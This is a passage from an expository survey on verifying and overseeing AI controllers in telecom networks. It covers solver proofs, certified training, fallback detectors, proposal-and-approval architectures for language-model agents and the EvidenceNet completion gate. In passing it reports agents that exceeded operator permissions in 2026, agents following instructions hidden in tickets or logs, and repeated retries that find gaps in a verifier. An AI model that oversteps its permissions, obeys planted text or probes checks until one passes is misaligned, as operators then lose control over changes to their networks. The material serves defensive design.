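I(x₁) means that the run can start at x₁, T(x, x′) means that x′ can follow x, and B(x) means that the controller does something forbidden at x. To check a rule about what should eventually happen, whiRL instead searches for a loop of states that never includes the desired action.

Aurora's input contains the last ten measurements of each of three quantities. T requires each quantity's measurements in x′ to be those in x, shifted by one place, with a new one at the end. Nobody can predict exactly how other traffic will react, so T allows a wide range of new measurements. As with other rough models, a pass is sound but a violation may be a false alarm.

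| Controller | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, doesn't stay at one rate forever | No violation for k up to 10 |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually speeds up | Violation: slows to the minimum rate and stays there |
| Aurora | With high loss and little delay, slows down at once | Violation: keeps its rate |
| Aurora | With high loss and little delay, eventually slows down | No violation for k up to 8; longer checks ran out of time after 24 hours |
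| Pensieve | With fast downloads, doesn't show a whole short video at the lowest resolution | Violations for videos of 12 to 36 seconds |
| Pensieve | With slow downloads and an almost empty buffer, doesn't keep choosing higher resolutions | No violation for k up to 8 |

A third controller, DeepRM, assigns computing jobs to a cluster. It broke three of its four rules, including both rules against starting a job when the cluster was full.

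Eliyahu and colleagues caution that they tested variants of these controllers. For example, they had to replace Aurora's neurons with ReLUs and retrain it. Some of the original systems also have extra checks that override bad decisions. They suspect that Pensieve is too cautious because its reward penalises interruptions heavily. More training didn't help Aurora, which obeyed the same rules after the first of seven training episodes as after the last and never obeyed the others.

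Finding no violation in eight decisions doesn't rule out one in the ninth. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) removed this limit with a method called k-induction, which checks whether the desired action could be missing from k consecutive decisions, starting at any point. If it can't, the action happens at least once in every k decisions, however long the run. Proving that Aurora speeds up at least once in any two decisions under excellent conditions took a few seconds, and proving that it slows down at least once in any five under poor conditions took about 4.5 hours. Each proof also gives a deadline for the action, so a monitor can check the same behaviour in the live network.

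The first proof and the second row of the table can't both be true of the same network. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) reports that whiRL's developers have confirmed a mistake in their papers, and attributes whiRL's error on Aurora to a wrongly encoded property. Checks of even a small controller with a few short rules are therefore subject to the same specification errors as checks of ordinary networks.

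### Checking wide ranges of inputs

In these tests, "excellent conditions" meant a delay within 1% of the lowest seen and no packet loss. A controller could pass and still misbehave at 2%. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, check much wider ranges by comparing the controller with itself. The solver receives two copies. One gets any input x in the range, and the other gets x + s, where s is a small change. If π(x) is the controller's action and t the tolerance, a violation is

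|π(x) − π(x + s)| > t

A similar rule covers the direction of the change. Pensieve, for example, shouldn't choose a much lower resolution because the connection has become slightly faster. It has six resolutions, so only six possible drops span three levels or more. The researchers' tool, diffRL, checks each of these drops separately and allows each solver ten minutes.

The most striking violation was in CMARS. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 to 29 of the 30 units of radio capacity. Measurement noise could easily cause a change that small. Someone testing the controller by hand would have had little reason to try that pair of inputs.

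The solvers settled most questions about Pensieve when each input could vary over the middle 60% or 80% of its range. Over the full range, many checks ran out of time. If 19 inputs each vary over 80% of their range, the checks cover less than 2% of all input combinations. The excluded combinations have at least one input near the end of its range, such as an almost empty video buffer, where a bad decision does the most harm.

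Smaller controllers are easier to check. A version of Pensieve with 27,000 weights earned nearly the same reward as one with 103,000, but verification left about 45% fewer questions about it unresolved. An operator who needs a proof is better off with the smallest neural network that performs well enough.

### Training towards a proof

Engineers can learn from a failed proof that a controller is unsafe, but not how to train a better one. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) made the checker part of the training process. They have since renamed their method Canopy.

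Canopy's checker calculates with ranges. In the two-neuron controller with its original weights, let d lie between 0 and 0.2 and l between 0.5 and 0.6. Then h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1, h₂ between 0.1 and 0.4, and y between −0.2 and 0.8. The rule allows only values up to zero, which is one-fifth of that range, so the checker gives a score of 0.2. Training can raise this score gradually, whereas a plain "failed" would give it no direction. If R is the ordinary reward and V the checker's score, training maximises

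(1 − λ)R + λV

Yang and colleagues obtained their best results with λ = 0.25. They applied the method to Orca, which combines a neural network with TCP Cubic, a standard hand-written rule. Cubic sets how much data may be in transit, and the neural network regularly multiplies that amount by a factor between ¼ and 4. The main property requires that the amount not rise when delays have been high and not fall when they have been low.

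For each decision in 22 test scenarios, the checker split the range of delays into 50 pieces and tried to certify all of them. It succeeded on 50–66% of decisions for the first half of the property and 62–71% for the second. Orca's rates were lower by factors of 1.8 to 6.5. The controller with certified training also had a 95th-percentile delay 7–78% lower than Orca's, with similar use of the link.

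Many decisions still had no certificate, however, and Yang and colleagues consider full certification unlikely in practice. A missing certificate doesn't mean that the controller broke the rule, because the calculated range can be wider than the true one. A certificate covers every delay in the stated range but only the observed values of the other measurements. A cautious operator could use Cubic's value unchanged whenever a certificate is missing, but the neural network would then have no effect on up to half of the decisions.

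### Switching to a simple rule

The Simplex architecture switches to a simple controller before the system leaves the region from which it can recover. For video or sending rates, nobody knows how to draw that region. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switch when conditions no longer resemble those in training. Their learned controller is Pensieve, and their fallback is a simple rule that chooses the resolution from the amount of video in the buffer. They compared three detectors:

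- Novelty detection learns what network speeds looked like in training and switches after three unfamiliar samples in a row.
- An agent ensemble trains five copies of Pensieve from different random starting weights and switches when their choices disagree too much.
- A value ensemble trains five networks to predict the reward that one Pensieve will earn, and switches when the predictions disagree too much.

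The researchers used six sets of network speeds, two from real mobile networks and four artificial. Pensieve beat the simple rule every time it trained and ran on the same set. In the 30 combinations where the two sets differed, it usually lost to the simple rule and sometimes did worse than choosing resolutions at random.

All three detectors improved Pensieve's worst, average and median scores in those 30 combinations. Novelty detection had the best worst-case and average scores. The value ensemble had the best single result because it sometimes kept Pensieve running in unfamiliar conditions that Pensieve could handle. The agent ensemble's average was below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that its five copies learned different but equally good policies and so disagreed even in familiar conditions. The threshold then had to be so high that the detector missed real problems.

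Adding a detector lowered Pensieve's score in familiar conditions because the detector sometimes switched unnecessarily, but the combination still beat the simple rule. A higher threshold would reduce that loss but make the detector slower to react when conditions do change.

These results are preliminary and cover one application on emulated links. Novelty detection can also miss faults in familiar situations. If fast, steady connections were common in training and Pensieve still learned to show the lowest resolution on them, novelty detection would not trigger a switch. A solver can find that fault but can't detect when current traffic has moved outside the range it checked, so the two methods work best together.

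### Auditing a model's internal features

A controller can make the right decision for a bad reason. Suppose a model always moves a phone to a neighbouring cell when that cell's signal is strong, because the rules also called for a move in those cases in its training data. The model will pass its tests but fail when the pattern changes. Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, propose looking inside the model to detect this kind of error.

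Engineers start from the specifications of 3GPP, the organisation that sets mobile network standards. Under one clause, a network considers a handover (moving a phone's connection to a neighbouring cell) when the neighbour's adjusted signal exceeds the current cell's by more than a set margin. Engineers turn this rule into a short program that returns true or false. With a margin of 4 decibels, the program returns true for a neighbour whose adjusted signal is 5 decibels stronger.

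Offline certification then has two steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second neural network, re-expresses the model's internal activity as many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Engineers run many scenarios and look for features that are active when the 3GPP condition is true and inactive when it is false.
2. They switch those features off and see whether the model's decisions get worse. The damage must be much greater than from switching off the same number of random features, and must mainly affect decisions that the condition governs.

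A model passes if this works for every 3GPP condition relevant to its decisions. While the model runs, a separate verification agent checks whether the right features are active for each decision and whether the decision agrees with them. In monitoring mode, the agent blocks nothing but alerts the operator when the share of suspicious decisions exceeds a limit. In gating mode, it blocks each suspicious decision, and the network uses the standard 3GPP procedure instead.

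Jiang and colleagues tested the offline steps on a small language model that answered questions about recorded 4G signalling. They found matching features for 12 of 15 concepts. Switching off the 58 features for handovers cut accuracy on handover questions from 96% to 0% and accuracy on other questions by 8.5 percentage points. Switching off random features changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

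This is good evidence that the handover features matter to the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model is competent. Overall, the model answered only 59% of the test questions correctly, and two other models had about the same share of matching features even though they got fewer than one in ten right.

Neither runtime mode has had a comparable test. Both rely on the autoencoder, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks don't yet show that such features capture what a model computes. If the handover features are inactive, the model may have ignored the rule, or applied it through activity the autoencoder failed to separate. In the second case, the verification agent in gating mode would block a good decision. The operator needs the autoencoder most when radio conditions differ from those in its training, but it may also become less accurate then.

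An ordinary enforcer can already compute the handover condition and compare it with the decision. Looking inside the model adds to this check only if correct decisions made with the wrong features active predict later mistakes. Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how often suspicious decisions are also wrong, and until someone does, monitoring is easier to justify than gating. The method works only for language models, so it can't be used to audit Aurora, Pensieve or CMARS.

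### The effect of retraining

A weight of 10 on h₂ made the rule provable in the two-neuron controller. If the next round of training lowers that weight to 9, the output at d = 0 and l = 0.5 is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the program speeds up despite high loss.

Zangooei and colleagues also checked a larger controller, Pensieve, at several points in its training and found that some properties they had proved no longer held after more training. Such a change may not show up in the reward. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward and found that they failed in different situations. Some failed when the highest recent loss reading was at least twice the lowest, and others failed when the readings passed a fixed level.

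| Evidence | Effect of retraining | Work needed to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the controller | Doesn't apply to the new weights | Seconds to hours for each property, and the new answer may be "violated" |
| Canopy's certificates | Don't apply to the new weights | A new calculation for each decision |
| Novelty detection | Still applies if the training data are the same | Under eight seconds of training if they aren't |
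| Value ensemble | Predicts the old controller's rewards | About four hours of training for each of five networks |
| Audit of internal features | The list of features may be wrong | Both offline steps again, and possibly a new autoencoder |
| Filter or shield outside the controller | Still applies | None, unless the network or the rule changes |

A quick comparison of the old and new models can't replace the offline steps of the audit. Jiang and colleagues warn that the usual similarity measures can stay high even when the few features that matter have changed.

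TM Forum's definition of Level 4 includes models that keep learning. If a controller changes its weights every hour and a proof takes 4.5 hours, the proof always applies to an earlier version of the controller. The operator can avoid this by keeping the running controller's weights fixed and retraining a copy. The copy replaces the running version only after it passes the same checks, and the old version stays available in case the new one does badly on live traffic.

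## Language-model agents that configure networks

Aurora and Pensieve turn a few measurements into one decision, whereas a language-model agent takes an operator's sentence, reads logs and configurations, and writes router commands. Someone at the retailer could type "Move the tills' traffic to C, but keep guests away from the payment servers" and get back a list of commands for A, B and C.

A solver can prove very little about a language-model agent that configures networks. Solvers ran out of time on many questions about Pensieve, a neural network with about 100,000 weights, and language models have billions. It is also impossible to write down the range of sentences an operator might type. Evidence for trusting the agent therefore has to come from checking each change it proposes.

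### Proposal and execution

Published systems mostly share one arrangement, in which the model proposes a change and separate software checks, authorises and executes it. The August 2026 review by Zhang and colleagues, which argued that authority must follow evidence, sets out a reference version:

1. The agent collects configurations, tickets, logs and a map of the network, and writes a proposal.
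2. Ordinary software checks the proposal's syntax, the operator's policies and rules such as the one about guests. It may also try the change in a digital twin.
3. If a check fails, the proposal goes back to the agent with the reason.
4. A person or an established authorisation process approves the proposal.
5. The existing controller sends the commands, in stages where that makes sense, and restores the old configuration if monitoring reveals a problem.
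6. The system stores a record that links the request to the checks, the approval, the commands and the outcome.

The worst a confused or manipulated agent can then do is write bad proposals. Manipulation is a realistic worry because an agent may follow instructions hidden in a ticket or a log. The review warns, however, that such an attack can break the boundary between proposing and executing, especially if the agent's tools have more permissions than they need.

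In 2026, AI agents in several industries went beyond what their operators had permitted. TelecomTV links these incidents to telecom operators' caution about autonomy. AT&T's technology chief has warned that AI agents could create security risks beyond any single telecom network.

Systems differ in how much of the task they give the model. Some assistants only diagnose problems. OSS-GPT, a research prototype, plans a series of calls to an operator's support systems, but a person must validate any call that creates, updates or deletes service state. In other prototypes the model only translates a request into an objective and constraints, and a conventional solver chooses the routes. *LLM4Net* (2026), a draft for an internet research group on network management, requires validation and an audit by the operator before a model's recommendation is executed.

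Language models are also too slow and unpredictable for urgent decisions. Zhang and colleagues leave those to controllers with bounded response times and give language models slower work, such as interpreting requests and coordinating repairs.

### Authority in production

The review scores nine of its 18 systems at C0, the lowest degree of delegation, and six at C1, where the system proposes an action and a person approves it. Two are between C1 and C2, and only one, Meta's Confucius, fully reaches C2 and handles routine tasks by itself. Most of the 18 are prototypes or benchmarks, so the few in production are better evidence of what operators accept.

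Alibaba Cloud's BiAn is at C0. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how it helps engineers find the device that caused a failure. One incident can trigger hundreds of alerts on each of hundreds of devices. BiAn summarises the alerts, analyses each suspect device by the company's standard procedures, and combines the results with the network map and the order of events. It then ranks the suspect devices and explains the ranking.

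BiAn's developers reported that, after ten months of use, it had cut the time needed to find an incident's cause by 20.5%, and by 55.2% for high-risk incidents. Engineers still decide what to do. If the first device on BiAn's list is the wrong one, they lose some minutes and check the second, so a ranking error does limited harm.

Alibaba's network repairs most anomalies automatically without a language model. In a typical week, predefined rules and automated procedures fix 2,377 anomalies, and engineers handle the remaining 202. The language model advises on this remaining 8%, which the rules can't solve. Automating these repairs would save the most work, but there is also the least evidence that an automatic repair would be right, since many of these cases are new or unusually complex.

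Confucius has more authority. It can execute approved workflows, but the model cannot approve changes itself. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Confucius turns a network-management task at Meta into a graph of steps that reuse the engineers' existing procedures and tools. The system verifies and validates the workflow before any step that may change the network.

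Meta reported two years of operation and more than 60 applications for Confucius, which is good evidence that engineers find it useful. These figures don't measure how often its changes are correct or how many bad changes the validation stopped.

Meta also runs a system that generates configurations with little or no help from a language model. Cai (2026) describes Matryoshka, which compiles engineers' designs into switch configurations for all of Meta's data-centre networks, where 800 to 2,000 configuration changes take place each week. A compiler suits this work better than a language model because the designs are already precise, with no natural-language request to interpret, and engineers can test the compiler once and reuse it for many changes.

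### Translating the operator's words

Before a verifier such as Batfish can check an agent's proposal, someone has to translate the operator's plain-language request into a formal property. If a language model does this and gets the translation wrong, the proposal can pass the check without doing what the operator asked.

Ding, in *Towards Intelligent Network Configuration Management with LLMs*, gives a helpful example. A university wants to prevent cheating and asks for ChatGPT's websites to be blocked in the exam areas, from Monday to Friday throughout May 2025. The request becomes five fields:

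| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source | OpenAI |
| Destination | Exam areas |
| Application | Web service |
| Time | Weekdays in May 2025 |
| Action | Deny |

This is a fair translation of the request, but software still has to replace "OpenAI" and "exam areas" with address ranges. If the list of exam areas leaves out a sports hall, the filter won't cover it. A verifier that uses the same list won't check the hall either, so it will report that the filter works. Even with a complete list, students could open another company's chatbot. The university wanted to prevent cheating but asked only for a block on ChatGPT, and no verifier can detect that difference from the five fields.

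The danger is greatest when one model writes both the configuration and the property. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly takes "payment servers" to mean only the addresses from 10.0.1.128 upwards. It writes a filter and a property that both cover only those addresses. The proof succeeds, but guests can still reach the other half of the servers. If an engineer had written the property, the verifier would have returned a guest packet to 10.0.1.5 as a counterexample.

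The retailer can avoid this because its rule about guests is permanent. An engineer can write the rule once, and the verifier can check every proposal against it, however the agent interprets the request. The part that changes with each request, such as which traffic to move, needs a new translation every time. For that part, the operator could ask to see a few packets that the new property allows and a few that it forbids, since a wrong address is easier to notice in an example than in a formula.

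People also find precise translation hard. In a user study for *MeshAgent*, a 2025 system for answering network-management queries, experienced professionals often needed hours to write accurate solutions to their own queries. The study also found that an agent's success depended heavily on how closely its prompts or training examples matched the real queries, which were too varied to list in advance.

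### EvidenceNet's completion contract

A correct proposal can still fail to take effect, for instance because a router ignores a command or a neighbouring router never learns the new route. Such failures are harder to notice when several agents share the work. Suppose the retailer lets one agent change only A and another only C. This limits the damage either agent can do, but it also means neither can observe the whole network. The agent for A may correctly report that A accepted its commands even though C has no connection to A.

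Zhang, Huang and Qiu built a system called EvidenceNet for this problem and describe it in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026). (Zhang and Qiu also worked on the August review.) Agents plan and propose changes, but only EvidenceNet can declare a change complete. That decision matters because the next step may be to move customers to the new route or remove the old one.

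The operator first needs a completion contract, which lists the observations required to establish each property. Each entry names a router, an exact query, a condition for success and a rule for how recent the answer must be. For the retailer's move to C, the contract might be:

| Property | Router to query | Query | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C exchange routes | A | List of neighbours | Includes C |
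| A and C exchange routes | C | List of neighbours | Includes A |
| Tills use the route through C | A | Row for 10.0.1.0/24 | Points to C |
| Guests can't reach the servers | C | Active filter | Drops guest packets to 10.0.1.0/24 |

The first property needs two observations because each router has to recognise the other.

Once the agents have made their changes, a program called the evidence broker has the queries carried out and stores the results. Each record contains the router, the command, the complete output, the time and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the output). No agent can create or edit a record. A language model, the verifier agent, then reads all the records, which together form a dossier, and gives its opinion. Finally, a gate applies the admission rule. With words in place of the paper's letters, the rule is:

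complete = covered ∧ consistent ∧ recommended ∧ (bound ∧ fresh ∧ satisfied ∧ supported, for every observation)

| Term | Condition | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Every observation in the contract has a usable record, and the verifier agent has judged each exactly once | Fixed software |
| Consistent | Records that should agree do agree, such as the tags two routers show for one route | Fixed software |
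| Bound | The record matches the broker's own data on the request, requester, router, command and output | Fixed software |
| Fresh | No configuration command has succeeded since the observation | Fixed software |
| Satisfied | The output meets the contract's condition for success | Fixed software |
| Supported | The verifier agent accepts this observation | Language model |
| Recommended | The verifier agent recommends declaring the change complete | Language model |

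All the terms must be true, so the verifier agent can veto a change but can't rescue one that fails a fixed check.

To judge freshness, EvidenceNet keeps a counter that goes up after every successful configuration command anywhere in the network. An observation made at a lower count is stale, and the broker must have it repeated. This is stricter than necessary, because a new password on B would invalidate the list of neighbours on C, but it is safe as long as nobody knows exactly which changes affect which observations. The gate also applies the whole rule again just before it declares completion. In the AWS outage, an Enactor had checked its plan's age only once, before a long delay.

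### Tests of the gate

For the first experiment, Zhang, Huang and Qiu recorded 45 sequences of router commands from agents working on three routing tasks. They replayed each sequence on fresh emulated networks, and a separate program checked whether the network met every requirement of its task. It did in 32 cases. EvidenceNet's results matched the separate program's in all 45 cases. A baseline that had only the records of the executed commands accepted none of the sequences, including the 32 successful ones.

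The comparison is a little unfair to the baseline, which received no observations made after the change. The result supports the modest point that an accepted command doesn't establish that the network is in the right state. The 45 agreements are also a small sample. None of the 13 failures was wrongly accepted, but by the formula for clean records, that rules out only wrong-acceptance rates above about 21% at 95% confidence, assuming the cases are independent.

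In the second experiment, the researchers tampered with the evidence. They compared EvidenceNet with a baseline that read the content of the observations but not their source or age. They also ran the gate without its verifier agent.

| Evidence | Did the network work? | Accepted by the content-only baseline | Accepted by the gate without the verifier agent | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
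| Clean | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A substituted record | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The baseline accepted all 27 dossiers whose evidence was stale, substituted or from the wrong router. In nine of those cases it declared a broken network complete. In the other 18 the network happened to be working, so EvidenceNet rejected a good result, which the paper's definitions count as a false rejection. Refusing is still the right decision for a gate that has to rely on evidence, since a neighbour list from B is not reliable evidence about C, but it would delay the operator until someone repeated the observation.

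The gate made the same decisions with and without the verifier agent, so the language model contributed nothing here.

### Language models as verifiers

A language model might still be useful for detecting problems that nobody has written a rule for. To test this, the researchers took six clean dossiers and made four altered versions of each. One version contained an outdated snapshot, another attributed an output to a command that wasn't in the contract, a third included a later observation that contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw router output. The gate's fixed checks had no rules for these defects and passed all 24 altered dossiers, so only the verifier agent could have stopped them.

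Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times. Both accepted all six clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones. A simple program with rules for exactly these four defects accepted the clean dossiers and rejected all the altered ones.

The program's perfect score is unsurprising, because the researchers wrote it to detect these four kinds of defect, and it would miss a fifth. Neither model changed its decision on any dossier in three attempts, so asking again or taking a majority vote would not have helped. The two models also agreed every time, so an operator can't treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

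A larger model, or one told to look for these defects, might do better. But an operator who can describe a defect precisely enough to instruct a model can usually write a rule for it, and a rule gives the same answer every time. The case for using a language model as a verifier depends on how well it handles unfamiliar evidence that no rule covers, and Zhang, Huang and Qiu acknowledge that they haven't shown any benefit in such cases. Until someone does, it is reasonable to let a model raise objections but not to count its approval as evidence.

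### Feeding failures back to the model

A failed check can also help the agent write a better proposal. The verifier returns its counterexample to the agent, which then tries again.

*What Do LLMs Need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (2023), by Mondal and colleagues, describes an early experiment in pairing GPT-4 with verifiers. On its own, GPT-4 wrote promising drafts with serious errors in syntax, topology and routing behaviour. The researchers then used verifiers to find errors and returned them to GPT-4 as new prompts until the configurations passed. People still had to write some of the prompts. There were about ten automatic prompts for each human one when GPT-4 translated a Cisco configuration for a Juniper router, and about six when it configured several routers not to pass one internet provider's routes to another.

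*MeshAgent* extracts invariants from sample queries and uses them both to guide the model's first answer and to validate the result. This consistently improved accuracy in three network-management applications. Because the invariants come from the samples, they may omit a rule that no sample involved.

EvidenceNet provides a recent test of feedback from a running network. Zhang, Huang and Qiu introduced three faults, each on one router: a wrong setting for a neighbour, a filter attached in the wrong place and a wrong network type. They tested each fault three times without repair and three times with one round of repair, in which an agent received the failed observations and planned a fix. All nine runs without repair failed, while both the gate and the separate evaluating program passed all nine runs with repair.

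But every repair sent configuration commands to all three routers, although only one was faulty. Some of the commands may only have repeated existing settings. Even so, each extra router on a live network is another place where a mistaken command could do harm. Limiting each agent to one router also helps an operator less if repair plans routinely involve all of them.

Repeated attempts also weaken a check. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are right, 45% are wrong in ways the verifier detects, and 5% are wrong in ways it misses. If the agent gets one attempt, 5% of requests end in a harmful change. If it can try again after each rejection, with the same odds, every request eventually produces a proposal that passes, and the harmful share rises to

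0.05 / (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 9%

Repeated attempts give the agent more chances to find gaps in the verifier, even though the verifier is as good as before. Good feedback can more than offset this by improving later attempts. Feedback can also lead the agent to satisfy the property in a useless way, for example by blocking all traffic to the servers. EvidenceNet allows only one round of repair, mainly because each attempt changes the network again.

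### The limits of EvidenceNet

The tests used six tasks on small emulated networks with one version of one routing program. Each agent controlled one router. The results do not show how the method would perform with hundreds of routers, several vendors or many changes at once.

EvidenceNet also assumes that routers report their configurations accurately, even when those configurations are wrong. An attacker who controls C could make it report a filter that it doesn't apply, and the gate would accept the record. The gate, the broker and the other fixed programs must also be free of serious faults. The implementation added about 10,000 lines of code, and earlier studies of verified systems found most of the bugs in this sort of connecting code.

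When an engineer logs in to C directly, the counter doesn't advance, so old observations still appear fresh. The broker also makes its observations one after another, so A may change its routes while C is answering. The system waits for a fixed period after each change, which makes this less likely but doesn't prove that the routers have settled.

EvidenceNet can't make up for a property the operator left out of the contract, any more than a proof can make up for a missing rule.

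### Sharing trust between vendors

An agent often relies on tools from other companies. Suppose a mobile operator's planning agent, built by vendor A, gets advice on how to tilt the antennas from vendor B's tool. B notices that a faulty update has made the tool unreliable and restricts the tool in B's own systems. A's agent receives no notice of this and continues to follow the tool's advice.

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, published in July 2026 by Sharma, Uttam and Kumar of Ericsson, proposes a standard that gives every tool a trust state. Other vendors' systems could read this state and would be notified when it changes. The mechanism would extend 3GPP's existing management standards.

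| State | What the tool may do | Default condition for moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Work under close observation, for at least seven days | A critical violation leads straight to Revoked |
| Trusted | Everything within its scope | Score below 70 |
| Monitored | The same, with closer monitoring | Score below 50, after at least 24 hours in this state |
| Restricted | Read data but change nothing | Score below 20, after at least four hours in this state |
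| Revoked | Nothing | The operator confirms its removal |
| Deregistered | Nothing, permanently | None |

The score starts at 100 and falls with bad behaviour. If pᵢ is the size of a problem on a scale from 0 to 100 and wᵢ its weight, then

score = 100 − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

In the paper's example, the antenna tool's advice drifts 60% of the way to the largest permitted deviation. Drift has a weight of 0.3, so this lowers the tool's score by 18 points. Worse network performance removes another 10 points and an unusual event removes 3, so the score falls to 69 and the tool becomes Monitored. Tools that depend on it directly lose half as many points, and tools one step further away lose a quarter as many. The system can also list the changes the tool made in the previous 72 hours, so that engineers know what to review.

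The gradual steps prevent a brief disturbance from shutting down a useful tool, but they also make the scheme slow. With the default settings, a tool takes at least 28 hours to go from Trusted to Revoked, and it can still change the network for the first 24. The Rogers core stopped working within 15 minutes of one bad change. An agent from another vendor can stop using the tool as soon as it receives the first notification, and an operator can speed up the steps by changing the policy, but both require someone to have prepared for the case.

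The weights are questionable for a similar reason. Sharma and colleagues give 15 points as an illustrative deduction for a scope violation, such as a tool accessing equipment it has no permission to touch. A tool with a perfect score would still be rated Trusted, at 85, after one such violation. But a single clear violation seems a good reason to block a tool at once, whatever its average behaviour has been.

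The evaluation is a simulation with three vendors, 15 agents and 30 tools. Vendors learned of a problem after an average of three hours with no trust system, 33 minutes when each vendor had only its own system, and 55 milliseconds with the shared standard. These times mostly follow from delays that the authors assumed in the model, based on design targets and published benchmarks.

The number of affected services fell from 7.71 to 3.01. A variant in which each pair of vendors built its own connection reduced it to 3.24, so most of the benefit comes from telling other vendors, by whatever means. The standard's main advantage is that five vendors would need five implementations instead of ten separate connections. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because the paper calculates them from how often agents use a tool before the problem becomes known, but at its stated rate of two uses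 a minute, three hours would allow about 360 uses and 55 milliseconds almost none.

Passing penalties on to dependent tools was only moderately accurate. In a separate test, it caught 91.7% of the affected tools, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted were working properly.

The proposal's most serious weakness is that the vendors supply the information. Each vendor scores its own tools, using its own thresholds, and has a commercial reason to overlook their faults. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and add that vendors may also exaggerate problems with competitors' tools, but the simulation included no dishonest vendors.

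They suggest signed evidence and outside auditors as future work. A signature would stop a vendor from quietly altering a report, but it can't show that the report was true when the vendor signed it. Zhang, Huang and Qiu make the same point about router observations. The operator is better able to check whether a report is true because it owns the network. If dropped calls increase in the cells where a tool has tilted the antennas, the operator can block the tool even while the vendor still lists it as Trusted.

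## From separate checks to a decision to delegate

An operator deciding whether a controller may change the network on its own can use more than one kind of evidence. A proof establishes that a rule holds under certain assumptions. A monitor can check those assumptions while the network runs, and an enforcer can limit the harm when one fails.

### A bound on the chance of harm

Take the retailer's proof that no guest packet reaches a payment server, with the same filter on B and C. Once the proof passes, a change by the controller can let guests in only in two ways. Either the specification or the checker contains an error, or an assumption is false and nothing catches this in time. Let s be the probability of such an error, a the probability that an assumption fails, and d the share of failed assumptions that the monitor and the enforcer catch before any harm. Then

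Pr(harm) ≤ s + a(1 − d)

As an illustration, let s be 1 in 10,000, a be 1 in 1,000 and d be 95%:

0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00015

The chance of harm is at most 1.5 in 10,000 per change, or at most 1.5% a year for a controller that makes 100 such changes annually.

| Safeguards | Harmful changes per 10,000, at most |
|---|---|
| Proof alone | 11 |
| Proof, with 95% of failed assumptions caught in time | 1.5 |
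| Proof, with 99% caught in time | 1.1 |
| Proof with half as many specification and checker errors, and 95% caught | 1 |

The monitor and the enforcer remove most of the risk, but improving them further achieves little, because specification and checker errors make up two-thirds of the risk that remains.

The retailer can measure some of these numbers much more easily than others. To support a value of 95% for d, engineers can break assumptions on purpose in a test network, for example by deleting C's filter. By the formula for clean records, 59 catches in a row are enough for 95% confidence. Supporting the value of a takes about 3,000 changes without a failed assumption. The retailer knows least about s, the largest term in the bound. Supporting its value takes about 30,000 changes without an error, and even then an error may have gone unnoticed, because no alarm sounds when a packet breaks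 a rule that nobody wrote.

Checking assumptions often gives the retailer more time than checking the rule itself. If someone deletes C's filter while all traffic goes through B, no guest can reach the servers until traffic moves to C. If the monitor reads the filter every ten minutes and cables break at random about once a month, the chance that one breaks before the next reading is about 1 in 8,600. The retailer loses this extra time if the controller itself moves traffic to C just after the deletion, so the enforcer should read C's filter again immediately before each move.

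### A mistake that the proof and the monitor share

Suppose the checker and the monitor both take their list of links from one topology feed, a program that keeps a map of the network. Engineers connect a new cable directly from A to D, and the feed misses it. The checker finds two paths on the map, each with a filter, and passes the network. The monitor uses the same map, confirms that B and C have loaded their filters, and raises no alarm. Meanwhile, A sends guest packets to D over the new cable, which has no filter.

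If a fifth of all failed assumptions come from the feed, the monitor misses 2 in 10,000 changes completely. It still catches 95% of the other 8, so the bound becomes

1 + 2 + 8 × 0.05 = 3.4 in 10,000

That is more than twice the original figure. Engineers who tested the monitor only by deleting filters would still report a catch rate of 95%. The original formula is correct only if d is the catch rate for the failures that really occur, which here is 76%.

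With c as the share of failures that affect both the proof and the monitor, the general form is

Pr(harm) ≤ s + a[c + (1 − c)(1 − d)]

Giving the monitor a separate source of data would bring the bound back to 1.5 in 10,000, while a monitor that still shared its data but caught every other failure would only lower it from 3.4 to 3. Setting c to one-fifth may also be too optimistic. Krentsel and colleagues found that wrong inputs to the controller caused more than a third of major outages in one cloud provider's network. If c is one-third, the bound is about 4.7 in 10,000.

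The retailer could fix this particular problem with a monitor at D that checks the packets on every socket, since that monitor needs no map. But the safeguards can have other things in common:

| Shared item | How the safeguards fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| List of guest addresses | The proof and the monitor both leave out a new shop | Label packets by the socket where they enter A |
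| C's reports about itself | C reports a filter that it doesn't apply | Send test packets from the guest Wi-Fi |
| Management connection | An outage cuts off the monitor and the rollback command | Put a rollback timer on each router |
| The written rule | Nobody thought of the cleaners' tablets | Have a second person write the monitor's rule from the security policy |

The last remedy is the weakest, because two people who read the same policy can easily make the same omission.

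### An assurance case for one permission

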